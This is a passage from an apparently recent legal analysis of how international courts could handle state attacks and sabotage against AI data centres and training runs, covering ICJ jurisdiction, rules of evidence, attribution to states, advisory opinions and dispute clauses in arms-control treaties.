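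| Friendship treaty | No: none exists | No: none exists | Possible for Japan or the Netherlands against the United States | No: the American treaty has ended |
| Chicago Convention | Possible if aircraft were used | No, unless drones were used | Possible if aircraft were used | Possible |
| Montreal Convention | No: China opted out | No: China opted out | Only against the United States, and only for harm to aviation | Possible for airports, not data centres |
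| Terrorist bombings convention | No: both opted out | No: both opted out | No: both attackers opted out | No: it excludes armed forces |
| Genocide Convention | No | No | No | No |
| UNCLOS | No: the United States has not joined | No: the United States has not joined | Possible for Japan or the Netherlands against China, at sea | No: Iran has not joined |
| Consent after suit, or special agreement | Only if Washington agrees | Only if Beijing agrees | Only if the attacker agrees | Only if Iran agrees |
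| Investment arbitration | Against China as host | Against the United States as host | Against the host | Possible against Bahrain |
| ICC, aggression | No | No | No | No |
| ICC, war crimes | Only if China accepts jurisdiction | Only if the United States accepts jurisdiction | Possible in Japan or the Netherlands | Only if the states concerned accept jurisdiction |
| European Court of Human Rights | No | No | No | No |

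### Who has filed a claim over the 2026 attacks

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Emirates, Bahrain or Amazon had filed a claim over the damaged data centres, though a confidential arbitration remains possible. The Gulf states have kept to diplomacy. In November the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council, their regional organisation, told the Security Council that Iran must pay full compensation for its attacks, Massoud reported in *GCC demands Iran pay full compensation for attacks on Gulf states* (2026).

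Iran's vice-president for legal affairs, Majid Ansari, said in November that the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal had registered Iran's complaint over the June 2025 war, and that a second complaint, over the 2026 war, was in the last stage of registration. Anadolu Ajansı's *İran, ABD ve 4 Avrupa ülkesinde, savaş suçları iddiasıyla hukuki süreç başlattı* (2026) also quoted him as saying that Iran had begun proceedings in the courts of the United States and four European countries. The second complaint could in principle include the Tehran data centres, but Iran has not published it. It would also have to wait behind Case A-34 and a case that has been pending for thirty years.

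Iran's own courts move faster and have awarded nearly $300 billion against the United States, with claims pending against Jordan and several Gulf states, according to officials quoted in Israel National News' *Iran says it is suing US, Jordan, and Gulf states* (2026). Gulf News' *Iran seeks $290 billion in damages against the US* (2026) gives a slightly lower sum, which covers decades of American strikes and sanctions. State immunity makes courts elsewhere unlikely to enforce these awards, but Iran says it has seized some American assets and vessels under them.

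A claims commission would suit the Gulf states and Amazon better than most of the courts in the table. The Security Council set one up in 1991, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and funded the payments with a share of Iraq's oil revenue. By 2022 it had paid $52.4 billion to people, companies and governments. Iraq had lost the war, and no great power was willing to veto the plan. Iran is less isolated, so the Gulf states would probably have to obtain a commission as part of a peace settlement.

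## Proving an attack and deciding in time

If a state finds a basis for jurisdiction and sues over a bombed data centre or a ruined training run, the judges must determine what happened, who did it and whether a government was responsible. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ (1986) said that establishing the facts was one of its chief difficulties, partly because both sides had acted in secret. Covert sabotage of an AI project would be even harder to prove, because it may leave no visible damage.

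### Who must prove what

Each party must prove the facts it asserts. The victim has to prove the attack and its link to the respondent, and an attacker that pleads self-defence has to prove the danger it was responding to. The judges cannot search a ministry or seize its files. Article 49 of the Statute lets them ask a state for documents, but if the state refuses, they can only take "formal note" of the refusal.

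How much proof judges require depends on the charge. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the ICJ (2007) said that charges of exceptional gravity need evidence that is "fully conclusive", a standard it applied both to the genocide and to Serbia's part in it. For the lesser charge that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide, it required a high level of certainty. In other cases the judges have used looser wording. Bills, in a Lund University thesis, concludes that the standard is flexible and varies with context. That leaves room for complaints like the one in *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka* (2005) that the Court had accepted serious accusations against Uganda on too little proof.

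*Corfu Channel* is the best precedent for a victim with no direct proof. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Britain argued that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, said he had seen mines being loaded onto two minesweepers shortly before the explosions. The ICJ said in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949) that such a grave charge required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

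Britain won anyway, because it had also argued that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned ships. Albania's control of its waters did not shift the burden of proof, but it made direct evidence hard for Britain to collect. The judges therefore let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that it left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the channel closely, yet it never protested the minelaying. The Court also sent naval experts to test what the lookouts could have noticed. On a moonless night, the experts heard a blacked-out motor boat 1,800 metres from a lookout post and saw it at 570 metres. The minelayers must have passed within about 500 metres of the shore.

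A victim of hacking could make a similar argument against the country from which the hackers worked. It would be harder to make, because a government may not know what passes through a commercial server, whereas a coastguard can hardly miss a ship laying mines for two hours.

### Evidence the judges trust, and evidence they never see

In *Congo v. Uganda*, the ICJ (2005) had to decide whether Ugandan troops had joined an airborne attack in August 1998 on Kitona, a base about 1,800 kilometres from Uganda. Congo offered an airline pilot's unsigned statement made more than three years later, an untranslated video of a supposed prisoner, and inconsistent press reports. Congo's own letters from the time had blamed only Rwanda. The judges found the allegation unproved. But they readily accepted that Uganda had captured the town of Beni, because the Ugandan commander had said so to an official Ugandan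 inquiry.

The judges explained that they prefer evidence from the time of the events, from people with direct knowledge, and above all statements that harm the interests of the state making them. They are cautious about material that was prepared for the case or comes from a single source. Much of what governments call attribution in cyberspace would be weak evidence by these standards. A report from a security company that the victim hired is material prepared for the case. If ten allies blame the same rival based on one agency's intelligence, the judges may count them as one source. Server logs and testimony from the engineers who found the intrusion would carry more weight.

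The preference for admissions also favours secretive governments, because those that don't face questions from legislators or reporters disclose much less. Nicaragua could use what American senators had disclosed about the mining of its ports. It could also quote President Reagan, who had defended covert action in general while refusing to discuss the CIA's role in an attack on the port of Corinto. The judges took this as an admission that the United States "had something to do with" that attack.

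The Court has done little when states withhold documents. Albania suspected that the British ships had orders to spy on its coastal defences. Britain refused to produce the orders, citing naval secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion from the refusal. Bosnia asked for complete copies of Serbian defence council papers that Serbia had partly blacked out. The judges declined to demand them, noting that Bosnia had ample evidence from the tribunal trying war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Judge Al-Khasawneh, in a dissent published in ICJ (2007), thought the Court should have required the papers or else drawn inferences more freely. His view is better, because otherwise a government can protect itself by classifying whatever incriminates it. The victim of a cyber operation is also unlikely to have evidence from another tribunal, as Bosnia did.

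The victim is not free to take the evidence either. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes, partly to secure mines as proof. The Court held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, although it relied on the minefield the sweep uncovered. A state that broke into a rival's servers to trace an attack might likewise win its claim and lose a counter-claim over the break-in.

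### Linking hackers to a government

A state is responsible for whatever its organs do, including its army and intelligence services, so if a military cyber unit corrupts a training run, the victim need not prove who gave the order. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), this holds even if the unit used an autonomous system that carried out the individual steps.

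Governments often act through other people. The victim then usually has to show **effective control**, meaning that the state either gave instructions for or controlled the particular operation in which the wrong occurred. The only alternative is to prove that the group depended on the state so completely that it was merely the state's instrument, a finding the Court treats as exceptional.

In the Nicaragua judgment, the court held the United States responsible for the acts of the Latin American agents who laid the mines and attacked oil installations, because the CIA paid them and they acted on its instructions. Although the United States also supported the contras and helped choose their targets, the court did not hold it responsible for their crimes against civilians, because they could have committed those crimes without American control.

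Bosnia asked the Court to relax the test. Serbia had financed the Bosnian Serb army and paid some of its officers, and the war crimes tribunal had held in its *Tadić* case that "overall control" of an armed group was enough. The judges refused because a state answers only for its own conduct, and they thought the overall control test stretched the connection between that conduct and the state's responsibility "almost to breaking point". They found no proof that Belgrade had ordered or controlled the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995, but they held that Serbia had failed to prevent it. Al-Khasawneh thought the strict test unsuitable for international crimes. The strict test does give governments a reason to limit their control over proxies, but under the looser test, a state that backed a rebel army could be liable for killings it had tried to stop.

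To apply the test to the covert tampering that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, imagine that a ministry pays a hacking group and gives it stolen passwords and a list of foreign AI companies. The group slips altered data into one company's training set, and the new model disappoints. The company's government would have to prove three things:

- **Someone tampered with the run.** Models also turn out badly because of faulty chips, poor data or mistaken design choices. The company might have to retrain on clean data to show the difference, and reveal its methods to the rival it suspects.
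- **This group did it.** Hackers can route an attack through several countries and copy one another's tools.
- **The ministry directed this intrusion.** The money, the passwords and even the list would probably not be enough. A message ordering the operation would be.

If the last step failed, the victim could still sue over the ministry's support for the group, as Nicaragua successfully did over American support for the contras. A bribed employee would be easier to connect to a government than a hacking group would, if the victim could prove what the people paying him had told him to do.

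### Force, intervention or a breach of sovereignty

Bombing a data centre is a use of force. A cyberattack that disabled the cooling and burned out the chips would probably be one too, since the result is much the same. The usual comparison is with Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen note in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* that many people consider Stuxnet a use of force, although no state has said so.

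Corrupting training data breaks no equipment, and Corn and Jensen think it is unlikely to count as force. France, however, said in 2019 that it did not rule out treating a cyber operation without physical effects as force. The *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, records its experts' disagreement on a related question in the law of war, whether disabling a system without damaging it is an "attack". A spoiled training run could cost its owner far more than a small bomb would, which makes a strict requirement of physical damage look arbitrary. But if financial loss alone were enough, sanctions might also count as force, which few governments would accept.

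Sabotage short of force may still be unlawful intervention if it is coercive, which Corn and Jensen say depends on the intended outcome. Secretly slowing a rival's project might not be coercive, because the rival does not know anyone is pressuring it. Sabotage meant to make the rival abandon a policy of racing to superintelligence looks much more like coercion. This is a problem for MAIM, because a threat of sabotage deters only if the rival understands what it is supposed to stop doing.

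Lawyers disagree most about operations that are neither forcible nor coercive. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that international law contains no separate rule against violating sovereignty by cyber means. France disagrees and regards a cyberattack on its systems as a breach of its sovereignty. Corn and Jensen are closer to Britain's view and conclude that a carefully designed operation against China's AI data might break no rule. *Corfu Channel* gives France's view some support, because the Court found a breach of sovereignty in a minesweep that it did not regard as a show of force. But the minesweep took place in Albanian waters, and the Court has never decided whether breaking into a computer from abroad is equivalent.

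### Proving that a rival's AI was about to become dangerous

An attacker might admit the strike and argue that it had to stop a rival's AI before the AI became dangerous, but it would bear the burden of proof. If it pleaded self-defence, it would first have to persuade the judges that a state may act before an armed attack occurs, a question the court left open in 1986. Corn and Jensen consider it extremely unlikely that China's development of AI amounts to an imminent armed attack on the United States.

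The facts would be just as hard to prove. The attacker would need to show what the rival's system could do, how soon it could do more, and what its owners intended. Its best evidence would probably come from spies and intercepted messages, which it would not want to disclose. The rest would be forecasts. In the Nicaragua case, the judges refused to treat a witness's opinion about what was probable as proof, calling it a "subjective evaluation of a possibility". A court might treat a forecast from an AI company's chief executive the same way.

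According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), some dangerous capabilities might need only a little further training of an existing model, which would give other states very little warning. That strengthens the argument for acting early but makes it harder to prove that the danger was imminent. States could help by agreeing in advance on a measurable red line, such as a certain level of hacking ability. Judges could more easily decide whether a model had crossed that line than whether it would have become a superintelligence.

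For sabotage short of force, the attacker could instead plead necessity, a narrow excuse for breaking the law to avert a grave and imminent peril. Hungary pleaded it after abandoning a dam project on the Danube over environmental fears. In 1997 the Court accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain to happen, but found the harm Hungary feared too uncertain. Present forecasts about superintelligence would have trouble passing that test.

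The judges would need technical help, and Article 50 lets them appoint any person or organisation to investigate or give an opinion. For an AI case they could choose computer forensics specialists to examine the logs, engineers to test saved copies of the model, and researchers who measure dangerous capabilities. Neutrality would be a serious problem, because many of the best candidates work for companies or governments with a stake in the result. In *Corfu Channel* the Court chose naval officers from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands. It later appointed two Dutch experts to assess the damage, and the order, which WorldCourts reproduces, required them to swear not to divulge secrets. Both governments still received the experts' report, and an AI company might not let experts see its model on those terms.

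Such experts could probably establish whether someone had altered a training set. They would find it much harder to agree on what the model would have become. They would also need access. In 1986 the Court decided against an enquiry partly because those conducting it might have had to visit the United States, which had refused to appear.

### Eighteen days or eleven years

| Case | Application | Ruling | Time |
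|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine v. Russia | 26 February 2022 | Emergency order, 16 March 2022 | 18 days |
| Nicaragua v. United States | 9 April 1984 | Merits, 27 June 1986 | 2 years 2 months |
| Congo v. Uganda | 23 June 1999 | Merits, 19 December 2005 | 6 years 6 months |
| Oil Platforms | 2 November 1992 | Merits, 6 November 2003 | 11 years |

The Court can act even faster than it did for Ukraine. In *LaGrand*, it issued its order the day after Germany sued. But it acts this quickly by postponing nearly all questions of proof, and it cannot begin until the victim files a case. A company might need months to discover that someone had corrupted its model. A single completed strike would also not justify an emergency order unless the attacker seemed likely to strike again.

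Full judgments take years because each side writes long pleadings, often after a separate round on jurisdiction. Nicaragua's case probably went faster because the United States had stopped taking part. Ukraine brought its genocide case nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and is still waiting for a final judgment. AI changes much faster than that, so a model that alarmed a rival on the day of a strike could be obsolete before the first hearing.

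The one advantage of delay is that evidence tends to come out. The Ugandan inquiry that helped prove Congo's case began only after Congo had sued. A judgment on an AI strike might similarly draw on later leaks and memoirs. It could also settle whether fear of a rival's AI can ever justify an attack, which would matter to governments considering another.

The Court can also award compensation, though this may take longer. After the 2005 judgment, Congo and Uganda failed to agree on a sum. In February 2022, more than 22 years after Congo sued, the Court awarded it $325 million, with the last instalment due in September 2026, according to Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*. The sum was far below what Congo had claimed. Much of the difficulty lay in proving how much harm Uganda had done and which losses its conduct had caused, according to *The International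 Court of Justice's 2022 Reparations Judgment in DRC v Uganda*.

The owner of a data centre could prove the price of its chips with invoices, but would have far more trouble valuing an unfinished model. No award could restore the owner's lead over competitors, or undo the release of a dangerous model that its developer had rebuilt while the case was pending.

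## Asking for an advisory opinion when a state will not consent

A government that attacks an AI facility can usually prevent the victim from suing by withholding its consent, but it cannot stop the UN General Assembly from asking the ICJ whether such attacks are lawful. The Court would reply with an advisory opinion, which needs no state's consent and is not binding. An opinion can still put pressure on a great power. Britain rejected one about the Chagos Islands in 2019 but signed a treaty six years later to give the islands up.

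### Who may ask, and by what majority

A state cannot ask the Court for an advisory opinion on its own, but Article 96 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly and the Security Council request one on "any legal question". Other UN bodies and agencies may do so if the Assembly has authorised them, but only on legal questions that arise within their own work.

A permanent member could try to block a request in the Security Council, which has asked for an opinion only once, in 1970, about South Africa's presence in Namibia. In the General Assembly, each member has one vote and none has a veto. Article 18 requires a two-thirds majority for "important questions", such as recommendations on peace and security, and a simple majority for the rest. Abstentions do not count toward the total. A simple majority has been enough for a request. The Assembly's 1994 request on nuclear weapons passed by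 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, slightly less than two-thirds of those voting. Opponents would need a majority to impose a higher threshold. In its reply to the 1994 request, the International Court of Justice (1996) said it would disregard how the votes were distributed.

### How the Court stopped insisting on consent

In 1923 the ICJ's predecessor refused a request for an advisory opinion because one side would not take part. Finland accused Soviet Russia of breaking promises of self-government for Eastern Carelia, a Russian border region, and the League of Nations asked the court whether those promises were binding. Russia, which was neither a League member nor a party to the court's Statute, objected and stayed away. The judges thought that answering would amount to deciding the dispute, and they doubted they could establish the facts without Russia.

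The ICJ has never refused to give an advisory opinion because a state did not consent. In *Western Sahara* (1975), Spain, which then governed the territory, objected that the UN General Assembly's questions concerned its dispute with Morocco. The judges replied that Spain had accepted the Court's power to give opinions when it joined the UN, so they could answer without its consent, although its refusal might still make an answer improper. They found it proper to answer in this case because the questions were about the territory's legal status when Spain colonised it in the 1880s, and the answers would not settle anyone's present rights.

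The Court went further in 2004, when the Assembly asked about the barrier Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory. Israel had not consented, but the judges saw the question as part of a wider subject for which the UN had long been responsible. They found the construction unlawful by fourteen votes to one, but Israel kept the barrier. Judge Buergenthal voted against because he thought the Court had too little evidence about the attacks Israel said the barrier prevented.

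The Chagos Islands were a harder case. Britain split them from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. It then removed as many as 2,000 people so that the United States could build a base on the largest island, Diego Garcia, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026). Britain refused to let any court decide who owned the islands. In 2017 the Assembly asked for an advisory opinion on whether Britain had lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius, and what legal consequences followed from its continued rule over the islands. Britain and its supporters objected that the request was really about who owned the islands.

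The International Court of Justice (2019) repeated its test from *Western Sahara*, under which it must decline a request if answering "would have the effect of circumventing the principle" that no state has to submit its disputes to judges without its consent. The judges considered why the Assembly wanted the opinion and whether the dispute belonged to a subject in which the UN had its own role. They agreed to answer because the Assembly had worked on decolonisation since its earliest days. They added that Britain and Mauritius could disagree about points of law without turning the request into a lawsuit between them. Twelve of the fourteen judges voted to answer, according to International Law Blog's *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on the Legal Consequences of the Separation* (2019), and the Court concluded that Britain must end its administration of the Chagos Archipelago "as rapidly as possible".

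Only Judge Donoghue dissented from the whole opinion. *Placing Sovereignty* explains her point that *Western Sahara* had not required a ruling on existing sovereignty, whereas the Chagos request centred on that question. She was right about the difference, since a state that must leave a territory has little left of its claim to own it. The test has also become easy to pass, because almost any serious dispute between two countries touches on something the Assembly has discussed for years.

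### Nuclear weapons, the nearest precedent

The Court has advised once on whether states may use a dangerous technology, after two UN bodies asked it about nuclear weapons. The World Health Organization (WHO) asked in 1993 whether using them in war would be unlawful, given their effects on health and the environment. The judges declined to answer, by eleven votes to three, because they had no jurisdiction. They reasoned that the WHO's job is to deal with the weapons' health effects, which are the same whether or not using the weapons is legal.

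Agencies have more success when they ask the Court about their own treaties. On 21 May 2026 the Court told the International Labour Organization that its 1948 convention on freedom of association protects workers' right to strike, the Centre for International Law reported. The UN's telecommunications agency could probably ask about the rules on cables and radio frequencies, but probably not about the bombing of a data centre.

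The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits a state to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The Court's opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, records written statements from 28 states. The United States called the question "vague and abstract" and warned that an answer could set back work on disarmament. Britain and France raised similar objections. The judges replied that they may answer any legal question, "abstract or otherwise", and that the Assembly decides what advice it needs. They added that nobody could show how an opinion would affect negotiations. They would apply existing law, and did not think they had to write "scenarios" or assess disputed technical and strategic information. They voted thirteen to one to answer.

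The answers below come from the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*.

| Answer on the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Vote |
|---|---|
| No rule specifically authorises it | Unanimous |
| No rule bans it completely | 11–3 |
| It is unlawful if it breaks the Charter's rules on force and self-defence | Unanimous |
| It must also comply with the law of armed conflict | Unanimous |
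| It would generally break that law, but the Court cannot say whether it would do so in extreme self-defence, with a state's survival at stake | 7–7, decided by the president's casting vote |
| States must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and complete it | Unanimous |

Of the seven judges who voted against the fifth answer, three thought nuclear weapons were always unlawful, while others, including Schwebel and Higgins, objected that the Court had left the most important case undecided. Campaigners often leave out the second half of that answer. Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion* describes it as a ruling that nuclear weapons are "generally illegal", which omits the tie and the exception.

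The nuclear states that appeared before the Court did not dispute that international law limited what they could do with their weapons. But none of the five great powers gave up its weapons or its policy of deterrence because of the opinion. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, tried to get a binding judgment on the duty to negotiate by filing claims against nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The Court dismissed all three of their cases in 2016 because it found that no dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. Four months later Britain added the reservation that now excludes most disputes about nuclear weapons.

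Two points in the 1996 opinion apply directly to AI facilities. The Charter's rules on force cover every weapon, and threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be. Deterrence by sabotage, as in MAIM, depends on threats. A government that threatened to bomb a data centre would already be breaking the Charter if the bombing itself would be unlawful. The rule would not cover a threat of sabotage that fell short of force.

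### What the Chagos opinion achieved

In May 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 116 to 6 that Britain should leave the Chagos Islands within six months. Britain rejected the International Court of Justice's opinion as merely advisory and had not left when the deadline passed on 22 November.

The opinion then had more effect than its advisory status suggested. Mauritius had asked judges of the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg to draw its sea boundary with the Maldives. The Maldives objected that the judges could not do so without Britain. This was the Monetary Gold argument, which often protects absent states at the ICJ. In January 2021 the judges held that the opinion had legal effect although it was not binding, and that Britain's claim to the islands was now a mere assertion. In 2023 they drew the boundary on the basis that the islands belonged to Mauritius.

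Britain's Conservative government opened talks with Mauritius in 2022, and Labour signed a treaty on 22 May 2025. The treaty recognises Mauritius as sovereign over the Chagos Islands and lets Britain keep the base on Diego Garcia for at least 99 years, at a cost of at least £120 million a year. Keir Starmer's government feared that international courts could rule against British sovereignty, according to Anadolu Agency's *British premier seeks to 'recast' UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands* (2026). The foreign office minister Stephen Doughty told Parliament that his government had inherited a base with "no legal certainty for future operations", as recorded in Hansard's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill* (2026). Stressing the legal danger helped ministers defend an unpopular deal, but the worry was probably genuine, because the Conservatives had already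 held eleven rounds of talks with Mauritius.

The treaty is still not in force. President Trump had supported it, but in January 2026 he called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY" during a quarrel over Greenland. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) also blames Britain's refusal to let the United States use the island for offensive operations against Iran. Britain wants to update its 1966 agreement with the United States about the base before it ratifies the treaty. Officials had settled the text of the update, but Trump's change of mind stopped them from signing it, and the British bill ran out of time that spring. Conservative politicians argued that ratification would itself breach the 1966 agreement. Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026) rejected that reading, which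 suggests the obstacle is more political than legal. In September the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said Britain "can't go ahead without American support".

Andy Burnham, now prime minister, said in November that he wanted to "recast the arrangement", perhaps on the model of the American agreement with Denmark over Greenland. Prime Minister Navin Ramgoolam of Mauritius answered that the treaty already follows that model, because it allows a foreign base on a sovereign state's territory with its consent (allAfrica's *L'île réclame des actes et se prépare à une bataille juridique* (2026)). The two agreed to work on a shared plan by the end of the year. By late November Britain had not ratified the treaty, and Mauritius was considering legal action if the plan did not appear, according to Le Mauricien's *Chagos : un ultimatum diplomatique avant fin décembre* (2026).

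AllAfrica's *Quand le droit se heurte à la puissance* (2026), a column from a Mauritian newspaper, asks what a legal victory is worth without the political means to use it. The opinion helped Mauritius a good deal with Britain, which went from rejecting its claim to signing a treaty that accepted it. It helped much less with the United States, which runs most of the base and can hold up the treaty although the opinion contained no orders for it. More than seven years after the opinion, Mauritius still does not govern the islands.

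### The climate opinion

In 2023, after a campaign by Pacific law students and the government of Vanuatu, the Assembly asked the Court what states must do about climate change. The Court answered unanimously in July 2025 that states have legal duties to protect the climate and can face consequences for breaching them. On 20 May 2026 the Assembly voted 141 to 8 for a resolution supporting the opinion. Neither the opinion nor the resolution is binding.

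The vote shows that states approve of the opinion, but not that they will comply with it. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in January 2026, six months after the opinion. Bjorn-Oliver Magsig, a law lecturer interviewed in *Climate crisis* (Kouchakji, 2025), expects the opinion to have most effect in national courts, where campaigners can sue their own governments. National courts would be little help after a strike on a data centre by another state, because state immunity would usually protect the attacker from being sued there.

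### A question about preventive attacks on AI

The Assembly could ask the Court something like this:

> 1. In what circumstances, if any, does international law permit a State to threaten or use force against a facility in another State to prevent anyone from developing or operating there an artificial intelligence system that it considers dangerous?
> 2. What rules apply when a State pursues the same aim through cyber operations or other acts that do not amount to force?

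The words "in what circumstances, if any" prompt the judges to set out conditions, whereas the 1994 question pushed them towards a yes or a no. The phrase "considers dangerous" means they do not have to decide how dangerous any system is. The draft names no country. It also omits the phrase "legal consequences", which the Assembly used in the barrier and Chagos requests, because in each case it led the judges to tell a particular government what to do.

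The law does need clarifying, because the Court has never decided whether a state may strike before an armed attack occurs. Lawyers disagreed about this when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor interviewed in *Airstrikes on Iran* (Mekay, 2025), said that pre-emptive strikes are always illegal without the Security Council's authorisation. Federica D'Alessandra of the International Bar Association thought that the law permits them if the threat is imminent, and that the attacker must produce enough information to prove it is. A government that struck an AI laboratory would lose under the first view and have a difficult case under the second.

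The draft question could cover anything from a huge training cluster to an office server, but that vagueness would not stop the Court, which has answered broader questions and can narrow this one itself. The greater danger is a vague answer. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court left open what a state may do when its survival is at stake, and a government afraid of a rival's superintelligence would claim to be in that position. That would misread the opinion, which discussed how a state may defend itself, not whether it may attack first. Even so, a second opinion that ended in a tie could give an attacker more to quote than it has now. That risk is more a reason for the Assembly to hesitate before asking than for the Court to refuse to answer.

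A stronger objection is that the Court may lack the facts it needs. It must have enough information to settle any disputed fact on which its answer depends. For Chagos it had British government files from the 1960s and written statements from 31 states and the African Union. On climate it could rely on scientific reports that governments had already approved. The evidence about advanced AI is more secret and more disputed. The judges could state the conditions for a lawful strike without knowing much about any particular model. But in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court began by saying that it need not evaluate the technology, and ended by giving "the elements of fact at its disposal" as one reason it could not reach a firm conclusion. The General Assembly could reduce this risk by sending the Court an agreed summary from the scientific panel on AI that the Assembly created in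 2025.

**The Security Council's role** is the weakest reason for the Court to refuse to give an opinion. The Charter gives the Council primary responsibility for peace, and Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations about a dispute while the Council is dealing with it. But the Court held in the barrier case that a request for an opinion is not a recommendation. If a permanent member carried out the strike, it could veto Council action, which would make the Court's advice more useful. The opinion would have to make an exception for an attack that the Council had authorised, since the Charter lets the Council authorise force.

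### Does the procedure evade consent?

The timing of the request would affect how serious this objection was. If the Assembly asked for an opinion a week after an American strike on a Chinese data centre, the United States would say that China was suing it through the Assembly. The Court would probably answer anyway, because the Charter lets the Assembly consider the general principles of peace and security. Even if the Assembly asked before any such strike, the United States could argue that the request was really about the 2025 bombing of Iran, which is now before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal.

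The Chagos case makes it hard to maintain, as supporters of the procedure usually do, that a state that withheld its consent loses nothing because advisory opinions are not binding. The UN General Assembly relied on the opinion to set Britain a deadline for withdrawing from the islands, and a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated the question of sovereignty as settled.

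The Court gave a better reply in *Western Sahara*, which was that every UN member accepted the advisory procedure when it joined, whereas Soviet Russia had not done so in 1923. That justifies asking the Court what the law is. It is a weaker justification for asking the Court to judge one government's conduct, because states that insisted on consenting to lawsuits are unlikely to have meant that a majority in the Assembly could consent on their behalf. The draft question should therefore survive even Donoghue's objection, since an answer would not decide who owns anything or who has broken the law. But an attacker could accept the whole opinion and still insist that its strike met the conditions.

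## Writing dispute settlement into an agreement on AI

States that want a court to rule on particular strikes could consent to its jurisdiction in advance, in a treaty that limits advanced AI. The obvious models are the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but their drafters mostly kept the most important disputes out of the courts.

### Court clauses in arms-control treaties

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 has no court clause. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how violations go to the Security Council through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements*, Fisher and Mayhew (2023) count six countries that the agency has reported: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria. *Disputes on Nuclear Proliferation*,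 a chapter by a former German defence ministry official, concludes that Council measures had not solved any of the reported cases. Romania's case needed little resolution, because a new government had itself asked for an inspection of its predecessor's work.

| Treaty | Route to a court | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | ICJ, if all sides consent | No ICJ judgment rests on it |
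| NPT, 1968 | None | – |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None; members may consult or complain to the Security Council | Formal consultations twice |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | ICJ, if both sides consent | Not by 2019 |
| IAEA Statute, 1956 | ICJ, at one side's request | No ICJ judgment rests on it |
| IAEA safeguards agreements | Arbitration, except over suspected diversion of nuclear material | Not by 2023 |

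Some early treaties had no procedure. *Multilateral Arms Control and Disarmament Treaties* (Dorn, 2012) lists none for the 1925 ban on using chemical and biological weapons or the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states refer a dispute to the ICJ "by mutual consent" (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article XIV Settlement of Disputes*). Two willing governments could do this anyway by special agreement. The convention's governing bodies may also ask the court for an advisory opinion. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, reported that nobody had used either route. She thinks negotiators probably preferred to keep disputes inside the treaty system.

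The IAEA's Statute is stronger. Any dispute over it that negotiation does not settle "shall be referred to the International Court of Justice" unless the parties agree on another method, according to the Centre for International Law's *1956 Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. All five great powers belong to the agency. But the Statute mostly sets out how the agency works and contains no promise not to attack other members' nuclear sites, so it would have given Iran little basis to sue after the 2025 bombing.

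The agency's safeguards agreements, which govern inspections in each country, provide for binding arbitration. The state and the agency each name an arbitrator, and those two choose a chair. During the negotiations, governments excluded disputes over whether a state had diverted nuclear material, because they wanted the agency's Board to decide them. The arbitrators therefore cannot hear the accusation most likely to provoke a strike. After Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, the agency investigated, and in 2011 its Board referred Syria to the Security Council.

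In *Legal Resolution of Nuclear Non-Proliferation Disputes*, Fry argues for giving judges a larger role. He answers the objection that these disputes are too political by arguing that many contain legal questions, such as how far Iran's right to civilian nuclear power extends. He wants states to take such questions to the ICJ or to arbitrators before the Security Council imposes binding measures that override treaty rights. He would leave vague promises, such as the nuclear powers' undertaking to pursue disarmament talks, to politicians. If he is right, disputes over an AI treaty would be suitable for a court only if the treaty's limits were precise.

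### Settling complaints in private

The United States and the Soviet Union chose to handle disputes through private talks rather than judges. Their 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles led to a Standing Consultative Commission, whose two delegations met at least twice a year in Geneva. Either side could raise suspected violations, and both kept the discussions secret unless they agreed otherwise. The commission had no neutral member and could not issue rulings.

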